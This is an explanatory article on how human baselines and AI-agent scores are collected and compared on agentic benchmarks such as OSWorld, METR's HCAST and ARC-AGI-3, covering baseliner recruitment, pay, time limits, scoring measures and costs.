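# Human and AI agent performance on hard agentic benchmarks: how the gaps are measured and what they show

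## What is being compared when a human score is set beside an agent score?

An agentic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system must complete by taking actions, such as clicking through a website, operating a desktop, calling software tools, or writing and running code. Older AI tests mostly asked a model questions and marked its answers. Developers use agentic benchmarks to track how much computer work AI can do. Many also publish a human score on the tasks, and readers often treat the gap between the human and AI scores as a measure of how close AI is to doing people's jobs.

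The gap between humans and agents is the difference between two scores, and each score depends on who or what took the test, which tools were available, how many tries were allowed, and what counted as success.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. For reading benchmarks, it is enough to define an agent as an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions in an environment and observing the results. The environment is whatever those actions can change, such as a copy of a website or a virtual computer.

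### One task, from instruction to verdict

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes an expense claim. A user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The user says that the receipts should be in the inbox and that the bank account can be used to cross-check them. The reimbursement guideline is already open on the screen.

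In the run that the benchmark's developers describe, the agent first scrolled through the guideline to find the account code for each type of expense. Then it opened the receipts. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and the agent had to pick out the total. The form also requires an employee number, which appears in neither the instruction nor the emails, so the agent found it in an old expense report. It checked the amounts against the bank's list of travel charges, wrote a short program to assemble three attachments, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim. The run took 493 steps across five applications.

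A language model cannot operate a computer alone. Other software, called the harness or scaffold, has to take each screenshot, pass it to the model, turn the model's reply into a mouse click, and keep track of what happened earlier. Anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The harness can greatly change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

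The tools available to people also vary. The annotators who recorded human solutions for *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web-research tasks, could not use AI tools or even the browser's find-in-page shortcut while recording.

Once a run ends, a checker decides whether the attempt succeeded. The checker may be a script, a model or a person, and a good one looks at what the agent changed in the environment, regardless of what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may announce a successful booking, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the checker compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. For the expense claim, it found an error in the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments, and the attempt scored 0.76 out of 1.

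Whether the agent succeeded depends on the measure. The success rate is the share of tasks finished in full, so this run counts as a failure, just like a run in which the agent did nothing. The partial score gives credit for the share of checkpoints met, and it can be much higher than the success rate. In June 2026 the best agent on this benchmark finished 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%.

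In a smaller example from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the agent must mark five unread invoice emails as read. If it marks only four, it earns partial credit but fails the task. If it marks all five plus an unrelated message, it also fails, because it changed something it should have left alone.

Both measures are valid. An employee whose claim the finance office sends back will care about the success rate, while someone who only wanted a first draft may care more about the partial score. But subtracting one measure from the other is a mistake. A gap is the human result minus the agent result on the same measure, so it is negative when the agent is ahead.

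### Which humans?

The human baseline is the result that people get when they attempt the benchmark's tasks. These people, called baseliners, vary a great deal between benchmarks, though a results table may label them all "human". *ARC-AGI-3* used members of the public with no special training and gave them one attempt at each game. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web-search tasks, used seven people who had first passed two trial tasks, so its average excludes anyone who could not follow the instructions. *WebArena* (2023), which tests agents on realistic websites, used five graduate students in computer science.

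Some baselines come from domain experts, people with training or experience in the tasks' field. The label calls for some caution, since *VeriWeb* credits its reference answers to "human experts" but reports their qualification as a bachelor's degree or higher. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends that developers state how many baseliners they used, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If the report calls them experts, it should also name their field.

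Sometimes the human score is the best of several people's. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the agent's job is to build other AI agents, two people attempted each task, and the agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks. Using the better person's score widens the gap. The better person may differ from task to task, so this result doesn't show that any one person beat the agent overall, and the paper finds neither side consistently ahead. *AppSci-Bench* also averages the agent's score over three successful builds, which narrows the gap by leaving out any failed builds.

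*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more uniform reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It would report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. This has an advantage over a single average, because a reader can see whether the system beats half of the sample or nearly all of it.

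### Four kinds of comparison

Researchers most often compare success rates on the same tasks. Yin and colleagues did this on copies of seven consumer websites, scoring people and agents by the same rule. On the unmodified sites, people passed 76.4% of tasks on a first attempt and 80.7% on an immediate second attempt. The strongest agent passed 72.1%, so the gap is 4.3 or 8.6 points, depending on which human attempt is used.

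The agents began every run with no memory of earlier runs, so the first human attempt looks like the closer match, but Yin and colleagues use the second when they compare pass rates with that agent. The two pass rates also cover different sets of tasks, since people attempted a subset of 140 and the agent's 72.1% is its pass rate over all 519.

Another approach is to count what the work took, in actions, time or money. Action efficiency, for example, is how few actions an agent needs to finish a task, compared with people. In *ARC-AGI-3*, if the human reference for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent's score for that level is

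(10 / 100)² = 0.01, or 1%.

The agent in this example finished the level, but a reader who mistakes the 1% for a success rate will conclude that it almost always fails.

A comparison can also use the time that tasks take people. Researchers measure or estimate how long skilled people need for each task, then find the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself may take ten minutes or a day to complete such a task.

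Finally, nobody can write a reliable script to decide success for some work, such as a legal memo or a slide deck. Judges can instead compare the agent's version with a professional's and pick the better one. If they prefer the agent's version in 45 pairs out of 100, the agent is close to parity, which is 50. That 45% is a preference rate rather than a success rate, because judges can prefer one memo to another and still think that neither is fit to send to a client.

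The same agent can score very differently under these comparisons. If it finishes every task people finish but needs ten times as many clicks, it matches their success rate and gets 1% on the squared efficiency score above.

### Points and failures

If people finish 90% of a benchmark's tasks and an agent finishes 80%, the gap is only 10 points, but the agent fails twice as often, on 20 tasks in 100 rather than 10. Whoever has to find and repair the failures then has twice as much to do.

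The same 10 points would mean much less on a harder benchmark. With people at 50% and the agent at 40%, the agent fails 60 times to their 50, or 1.2 times as often. And with people at 99% and the agent at 98%, the gap shrinks to a single point while the agent again fails twice as often. Write *h* for the human success rate and *a* for the agent's, both as fractions. Then

failure ratio = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *h*) = 1 + (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *h*).

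The gap, *h* − *a*, is divided by the human failure rate. As human scores approach 100%, that rate shrinks, so the same gap produces a larger ratio.

The ratio of the agent's failure rate to the human failure rate becomes unstable when people rarely fail. Suppose people fail 1 task in 50 and the agent fails 4. The agent fails four times as often, and the gap is 6 percentage points. If people had failed one more task, the ratio would have dropped to two, while the gap would have shrunk to 4 points. With small human samples, it is safer to report the ratio, the gap and the raw counts.

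The two scores don't show why people failed. In *WebArena*, graduate students completed 78.24% of 170 tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the job partly done. For instance, a student asked for a travel time might give the distance. An agent could score higher than these students largely by reading the instructions more carefully, without being any better at using a website.

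### Solvable, typical and expert

"Humans can do this" may mean that somebody can, that a typical person can, or that an expert can. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The clearest data on the gap between what a typical person solves and what at least one person can solve come from static puzzles, which have no environment to act in. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited people online to solve the grid puzzles of the original ARC benchmark, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. On the harder set of 400 puzzles, about ten people attempted each puzzle, with three tries each. The average success rate was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. An AI system that solved 80% would be about 16 points above the average and about 19 points below the share solved by at least one person.

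The chance that at least one person in a group solves a task can be much higher than the chance that any given person does. If each person has a 30% chance and ten people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A benchmark can therefore look more solvable simply because more people attempted each task.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of its games. This follows from how its developers chose the games. They tried each one on ten people and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a game that eight people failed could still qualify. The 100% figure is therefore compatible with a typical person failing many of the games. The developers also rank human action counts only among people who completed a level, so those who got stuck do not affect the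 human reference for that level.

*VeriWeb* gives two accounts of human performance, and the choice between them can reverse the comparison with agents. The first puts human performance very close to 100%, because human annotators produced the reference answers in sessions of one to two hours, and reviewers sent faulty work back for revision. This is good evidence that people can solve the tasks, but it is not a measured success rate, since the annotators' answers are the answer key. The second comes from a test in which five other people attempted 50 of the tasks, with 12 minutes for each. They completed none in full, and their partial score was 47% on the easiest level and 1% on the hardest.

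A research agent running OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 75% and 0% on those two levels, in roughly the same time per task. On the easiest level, the agent is 28 points ahead of people in a hurry and about 25 points behind people who had an afternoon and a reviewer. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions.

The claim about experts needs its own evidence, because outperforming the general public may reveal very little about how an agent compares with specialists. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* requires the agent to rebuild a metal bracket in design software from an engineering drawing. Most adults have never used such software, so an agent could outperform 99% of a representative sample at this task and still be worse than every working engineer.

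## How is a human baseline collected?

To find out whether an agent can match working engineers, researchers have to recruit engineers, pay them to attempt the tasks and decide how to treat the runs they abandon. Each of these choices can raise the baseline by making people look more successful or faster, or lower it by doing the opposite. A higher baseline makes the agent look worse by comparison.

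METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has published a detailed account of how it collects human baselines. Its HCAST suite (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full suite has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), ranging from building a simple web server to attacking a badly secured database. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 97 of these tasks, lasting from one minute to 30 hours, and describes how METR obtained the human runs.

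### Whom to recruit

METR looked for people who might plausibly do the benchmark tasks in their jobs. David Rein, a METR researcher and lead author of HCAST, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that timing a random person would be of little use, because that person would never do this work. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100.

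Screening for skill raises the baseline, since skilled people succeed more often and finish sooner. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR did time its own employees for one part of the data, 66 tasks lasting between one and 30 seconds. For HCAST, it used outside contractors. Their credentials suggest a bias towards strong performers, but that bias would make human times too short and understate the agents' abilities.

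Contractors, however well qualified, are also at a disadvantage because they have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues timed both maintainers and outside baseliners on a few real issues from METR's own code repository. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's fix scored only 0.25 out of 1. Across the four issues with times for both groups, the baseliners were roughly 5 to 18 times slower, often because they did not know the tools the project used.

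Four issues is a tiny sample, but the difference is very large. It also affects how long a task is said to take. One issue called for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes and a baseliner more than an hour and a half, while the AI agents of the time failed in about 30 attempts. Labelling this a five-minute task would have led people to expect the agents to manage it easily. The agents' results on these issues fitted the baseliners' times better than the maintainers'. An agent that matches HCAST's baseliners therefore matches capable newcomers, and may still be far slower or less successful than the employee who wrote the code.

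Filan raised a different worry about timing only qualified people. Someone who knows how to solve a certain kind of differential equation may need a couple of minutes, about as long as most people need to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. The two tasks look equally hard when measured this way, because the timing leaves out the years spent learning calculus. Rein agreed that this matters but defended the choice, because models could already answer science questions that few people can, yet they failed at much more ordinary work. METR wanted to measure how much work a task involves, separately from the expertise it requires.

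If stronger baseliners tend to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, while easy tasks would keep roughly their true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, identifies this as the one bias that could change the measured pace of AI progress, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

### Pay and instructions

METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task. On HCAST it added one bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. The first should raise the baseline by giving people a reason to persist, and the second should shorten their times. Together, though, the bonuses meant that a contractor who was stuck could expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or giving up, and moving on to a more promising task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted as many successful runs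 as possible, and the payment scheme helped them get those but lowered the success rate.

The same payment scheme can therefore make people look faster and less successful than they are, so a human success rate calculated from these runs would be too low.

The instructions also determine whether a baseline measures completion time or score. Each HCAST baseliner had a target score and could stop on reaching it, so METR could measure how long the task took. METR later used the same target to decide whether an agent had succeeded. In RE-Bench, a companion set of machine-learning research tasks, people from the same pool had eight hours to get the best score they could, which gave METR a score rather than a completion time.

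METR staff watched recordings of 50 runs and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task labelled "ten minutes" may therefore involve only five minutes of actual work. This overhead lowers the baseline on short tasks but hardly matters on long ones. For its one-second tasks, METR built a separate web application because its usual set-up would have added more time than the task itself took.

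### Tools, time limits and attempts

HCAST's baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the agents but could not use AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. RE-Bench allowed AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that its human scores may be too high as a result.

Taking away tools that people normally use lowers the baseline, as with VeriWeb's ban on find-in-page. The effect of AI tools is less certain. Rein mentioned a METR trial in which they slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% on average. The tools in that trial dated from 2025 or earlier and are now well out of date, but the result is a reason to measure an assistant's effect before assuming that it helped.

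A short time limit lowers the human success rate, and VeriWeb's limit of 12 minutes per task is an extreme example. A time limit can also make a task look shorter, because the average time of those who succeed excludes slower people who ran out of time. Suppose half of all qualified people would finish a task in six hours and the other half in twelve. With an eight-hour limit, the slower half fail, and the average time of those who succeed is six hours rather than the nine it would be without a limit.

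Extra attempts raise the success rate. In Yin and colleagues' browser tasks, a second try added about four points. METR let its employees answer only once on the multiple-choice versions of its very short tasks, so that they could not guess until they were right, but allowed repeated tries on the fill-in-the-blank versions. It ran each agent about eight times per task and averaged the results, which gives a steadier estimate of how often the agent succeeds than a single run. Counting only the best run would have given the agent extra attempts.

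### People who fail or give up

METR collected more than 800 human runs for the 2025 paper, totalling 2,529 hours. On the very short tasks, 236 of 249 runs succeeded. The people who attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks were skilled and were paid to succeed, but only 286 of their 558 runs did. For HCAST alone, Kwa and colleagues give 286 successes from about 460 attempts, though they excluded some of the other attempts for reasons besides failure, such as the use of banned AI tools.

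Some of the people who failed METR's tasks lacked the expertise for the task they were given. Others stopped for reasons METR could not establish, perhaps interruptions or boredom, and the pay scheme gave them little incentive to keep trying. Failures were most common on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Using more people per task makes the average steadier without pushing it in either direction. HCAST has roughly four successful runs for each task that has any. To turn them into a single task length, METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task length is

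(1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.

If a fourth person works for six hours and gives up, the task length is still two hours, even though the failure is new evidence that the task is hard. Discarding failures raises the baseline, just as it would raise a success rate from three out of four to three out of three.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. They had too few runs to work out how the chance of success on each task grows with time, and many of the human failures had causes, such as boredom, that don't apply to a model. They concede that the method probably makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what agents can do. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including failed attempts lengthened the agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

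Counting every failure at face value is no better. When METR calculated its baseliners' time horizon as if they were agents, it got about 1.5 hours, although it had been paying them for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to quit. Rein suggested using survival analysis, a method from medical research, which would count a person who gave up after six hours as someone who needed more than six hours. This seems the most honest treatment because it assumes only what is known, but Rein noted that it would take more people per task.

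### Scoring people and agents alike

If different checkers grade people and agents, part of the gap may come from the checkers. HCAST avoids this problem by using the same target score for both.

Grading people and agents by different standards is harder to avoid when people do the grading. For issues from its own repository, METR had graders judge each solution as if they were deciding whether to accept it into the code. Scores from different maintainers correlated at 88% to 91%, but scores from different contractors at only 50% to 60%. If contractors had graded the human work and maintainers the agents' work, the gap would have been hard to interpret, because stricter grading of the human work lowers the baseline.

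### When the people have AI too

*AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, takes its human baseline from people who work with AI. Each of its seven tasks is to build an AI agent that does a business job, such as checking supplier invoices against contracts. The brief leaves out important requirements, so the builder has to ask a business user, played by a language model, for them. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on cases the builder never saw.

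Two people attempted each task, and neither had helped write it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could question the same simulated user as the agent. They could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also ran on Opus 4.8, and the benchmark scored the people's systems and the agent's in the same way.

| Task | The two people | Agent, mean of three builds |
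|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent beat both people only at making slides. Across the seven tasks, people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54. But the weaker human attempts averaged 0.49 and the stronger ones 0.66, so the score depends more on which person does the task than on whether a person or the agent does it.

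Human and agent scores correlate at about 0.81 across the tasks, meaning that the agent tended to do badly where people did badly. However, there are only seven tasks, and much of the correlation comes from the bank task, where both people and the agent did very badly. Without that task, the correlation falls to about 0.46. A high correlation can also occur alongside a large gap, since an agent that scored exactly half the human result on every task would have a correlation of 1.

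The correlation may also exist because the people and the agent used the same model. If Opus 4.8 is bad at building a bank's customer-service system, both will do worse on that task. The result is therefore weak evidence that tasks hard for agents are also hard for people working alone.

This kind of baseline can show whether a skilled person adds anything to the AI, and in one respect these people did. They uncovered 83% of the requirements missing from the brief, compared with 59% for the agent. They consulted the simulated user throughout their work, typically more than 20 times per attempt, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build.

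However, the comparison does not isolate the person's contribution, because the harness also changed. People worked in Claude Code, while the agent ran in the benchmark's own harness, which passes the coding to a second agent and sometimes loses details in the handoff. Across all models, the compliance review builds that lost a needed detail about file attachments averaged 0.18, while the others averaged 0.44. Opus 4.8 lost that detail in 4 of the 18 builds where it mattered, but never failed to read attachments in Claude Code. A cleaner test would compare a person using Claude Code with Claude Code working alone, with the same model and scoring.

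A human-plus-AI baseline measures what people can do with AI's help, not what they can do by themselves. If an agent matches it, the agent may be very good, or the person may have added very little. The baseline will also change as AI assistants improve. It is still the more useful comparison for an employer choosing between an agent and a specialist who already uses AI every day. Testing whether AI has caught up with human skill requires a baseline from people working without AI.

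### What developers should disclose

Readers can allow for these choices only if they know about them. Besides the number, qualifications and recruitment of the baseliners, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI developers to publish:

- Anything likely to bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group.
- The human results, with a measure of uncertainty, and any important difference between the test that people took and the one that the AI took. For example, people may have answered only a random subset of the questions.
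- The time people had and the resources they could use. For full credit, developers also describe how they motivated people and how long people actually spent.
- If there is no human baseline, the reason for its absence and some other way to interpret the AI's score. A baseline may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe to collect, or it may be uninformative because people would find the test trivial or because weaker models already far outperform experts.

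All of this belongs in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the people.

STREAM was written for tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its baseline items also apply to agentic benchmarks because, whether people are tested on virology or web browsing, they need time, suitable tools and a reason to try. STREAM says that extending the standard to areas such as cybersecurity should be fairly easy. The consequences of a mistake differ, however. If people did badly because they had too little time, a model will seem more dangerous than it is in a biological evaluation, and an agent will seem readier for work than it is on an agentic benchmark.

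*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three companies' spring 2025 reports against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with other Gemini models but gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

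Their own comparison shows why the differences between the two tests matter. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini only had to choose a single correct one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, though the questions differed slightly. If the harder format lowered the experts' scores by a similar amount, it could account for a good part of any lead Gemini had on that test.

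STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can follow it fully and still have a poor baseline. It also has no item that explicitly covers how developers counted people who gave up. Anyone who adapts the standard for agents should add one, because that choice greatly affects METR's figures.

### Why long tasks have few baselines

The basic cost of a baseline is

people per task × number of tasks × hours per task × hourly pay.

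If two people attempt each of 50 tasks at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the baseline costs $10,000 for one-hour tasks, $80,000 for eight-hour tasks and $320,000 for 32-hour tasks. For tasks that take a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, it costs $1.67 million.

Real costs may be higher. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a member of METR's staff, estimates that collecting two baselines for each of the same 50 tasks, at 32 hours per baseline, would easily cost more than $1 million. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, so the estimate implies a rate of over $300 an hour.

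Failed attempts raise the cost of a baseline. If half of all attempts fail, each successful run takes two attempts on average, which doubles its cost if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so each successful run on a long task requires more attempts as well as more hours per attempt.

HCAST's human runs were cheap by comparison. Rein recalled that they cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks still cost more than paying people to attempt them. Rein expected baselines to become very expensive once tasks take weeks or months.

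Baselines take time as well as money. A 32-hour task takes a specialist four working days, and developers have to find people willing to spend those days on work that nobody will use. Meanwhile, agents keep improving. By early 2026 the best ones could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite, so the tasks that could still distinguish between them were the long ones, which cost the most to baseline. According to the essay, a benchmark may be out of date before its developers finish it.

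METR already lacks measured human times for most of its longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to its task suite, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. For the other 26, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would take.

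## How do agents and people compare on desktop computer tasks?

On short desktop tasks, agents overtook the published human score in December 2025 and were well ahead of it by August 2026. However, that score comes from students who were new to the software, and the benchmark's developers have since revised the tasks. Agents still fail to finish most desktop tasks that take people an hour or more. The main benchmark of these longer tasks reports how long people need but not how often they succeed.

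### The students' 72%

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use everyday programs, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice word processor and spreadsheet, and the image editor GIMP. Of the 369 tasks, 268 need only one program and the rest involve several. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the software lacks the feature the user wants, and the right response is to say so.

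Most tasks are small. One is to fill the background layer of an open image with green without changing the object in front. This takes at least six actions, the median for the benchmark according to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The people tested were computer science majors who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks. The median time was 112 seconds per task, but a good number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects the students spent much of that extra time learning unfamiliar programs.

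The paper's section on human performance does not give the number of students who took part, but its figures suggest that one attempt was counted for each of the 369 tasks. The overall score of 72.36% and the separate scores for five groups of tasks all fit a total of 267 successes in 369 attempts. The overall score therefore seems to show what a technically minded newcomer can do on a first try. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day might do much better on the spreadsheet tasks, but Xie and colleagues did not test experienced users.

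Human scores can also differ a lot between studies. People completed 88% of a sample of 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions as the OSWorld test, and about 78% of a different sample in WebArena's own study.

The best agent in the original paper, from April 2024, ran on GPT-4 and finished 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, 60 points below the human score. It had a limit of 15 steps per task and worked from a text description of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The best result for agents that worked from screenshots alone, which are closer to what a person sees, was 5.8%. Agents often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same actions or lost track of the task when an unexpected window opened.

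People scored between 71% and 75% on each of the five groups of tasks. The GPT-4 agent's scores ranged from 3% on tasks that involve several programs to 27% on tasks in GIMP and the code editor VS Code.

### A revised test with the old human score

By 2025 the benchmark had deteriorated. Websites had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and some checkers rejected correct work. For example, one task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the instruction didn't specify how to treat the empty line between them. Either choice was reasonable, but the checker could reject one of them. The developers had also marked a task about the background of VS Code as impossible, but agents found an extension that made it possible.

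According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people spent roughly two months addressing more than 300 reported problems in OSWorld. They released the repaired benchmark in July 2025.

XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checkers and edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI says the July update affected most of the instructions, and that the developers have changed about another 10% since. These accounts conflict, but under both, agents now face a different test from the one the students took.

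The developers do not appear to have retested people after revising the tasks. In their announcement, they still compare agents with a human score of about 72% "from our original study". Later comparisons that use this figure therefore compare agents on the revised tasks with people on the old ones.

The students would probably have done better on the revised tasks, though nobody knows by how much, because a checker that rejects correct work lowers people's scores too. Evaluators may also leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page, so many agent scores cover 361 tasks, while the human score covers 369.

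### Agents pass the students

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the results that the benchmark's developers have verified. The table shows some of the systems that scored above 72.36%.

| Date of result | System | Success rate | Attempts per task | Separate tool for running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Simular's Agent S3, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Chooses from 10 | Yes |
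| February 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 1 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 1 | No |
| April 2026 | H Company's Holo3 | 80.4% | 1 | No |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | 1 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 1 | No |

Simular's system was the first to outscore the students, by 0.24 points, which is less than one task. Unlike the students, it had the advantage of making ten attempts at each task and choosing one of them. In an earlier version that used only GPT-5, choosing from ten attempts raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%.

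An agent can easily make ten attempts at a benchmark task because each attempt can start from a fresh copy of the same virtual computer. On a real computer, some actions, such as emailing a client, cannot be undone, so the agent cannot always make ten attempts and keep the best one.

In February 2026, Lenovo's agent outscored the students without choosing among multiple attempts. In April, Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 did so without a separate tool for running code. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.0%, but the model is not among the verified results. Most verified scores come from one run of the benchmark, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference.

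By August the lead was much larger. Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of the tasks, while the students failed about 28%. The students would match it only if the 2025 revision turned about half of their failures into successes. That would be a large effect, but the revision addressed more than 300 problems in 369 tasks, so only testing people again on the revised tasks could rule it out.

The date of the crossing is less certain. Suppose that a third of the students' failures were due to faults that the developers have since repaired. Their corrected score would be

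72.36 + 27.64 / 3 = 81.6%.

In May 2026, an agent from the company Pointer, running on Claude Opus 4.7, scored 83.6%, the first verified result above that level. On this assumption, agents passed the students about five months later than the published figures suggest.

Some of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from letting agents take more steps. The original agents could take up to 15 steps per task, while most of the leading recent results come from agents allowed 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a 15-step limit and 62.9% with a 100-step limit, according to Yutori.

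Agents' scores may also have risen because agents got better at interpreting unclear instructions. One task is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some of the slides, several boxes also form a single group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. An agent that guesses well will score higher without being any better at using presentation software.

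People scored 72%, so ambiguity caused them to fail at most 28% of the tasks. Epoch AI concludes that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of the tasks, but the true share could be higher because someone could pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly.

The benchmark now has little room to show progress. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks it reviewed, so around 90% may be close to the highest score that correct work can earn.

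### Code instead of clicks

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks can be done without a mouse, using only a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands. Sometimes the user asks the agent to use the command line, for example to force LibreOffice to close after it freezes. In other cases the agent can choose. For example, it can install a VS Code extension either through the program's menus or by typing one command.

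In another 30% of tasks, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short programs. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet block with the value from the cell above. An agent can do this with a few lines of Python, although Epoch AI notes that a person would not normally work that way. The checker tests only the final state, so both methods earn the same credit.

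Together, these groups make up almost half of the benchmark. An agent could improve on them by getting better at programming, without getting better at finding buttons or dragging objects.

The verified results give some idea of how much code can help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in Pointer's harness, which included a tool for running code. The harness may have helped in other ways, so code may not account for the whole 9.4-point difference.

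Epoch AI saw some models download Python packages even though they had no code tool, so results without such a tool don't purely test clicking either. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two packages to help it move contact details from a set of documents into a table.

Part of an agent's OSWorld score may come from tasks it completed by running scripts instead of using the mouse. Scripts work just as well for someone who only wants a spreadsheet filled in, but they don't work on an old booking system that can only be operated through the screen. A high OSWorld score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can operate such a system.

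### Jobs that take an hour or more

In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. It also had the best result on *OSWORLD 2.0* when that benchmark came out in June, but it finished only 20.6% of the tasks.

The new tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median for the original benchmark. They also require more precision, since an attempt fails if it misses any of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints.

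The human times are rough. Two annotators assessed each task, and each gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. The developers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 1–2 hours and the other 2–5 hours, the human time for that task would be

√(90 × 210) ≈ 137 minutes.

The paper says the annotators timed the tasks, but it also calls the results estimates. Treating them as estimates is safer because the ranges are so wide.

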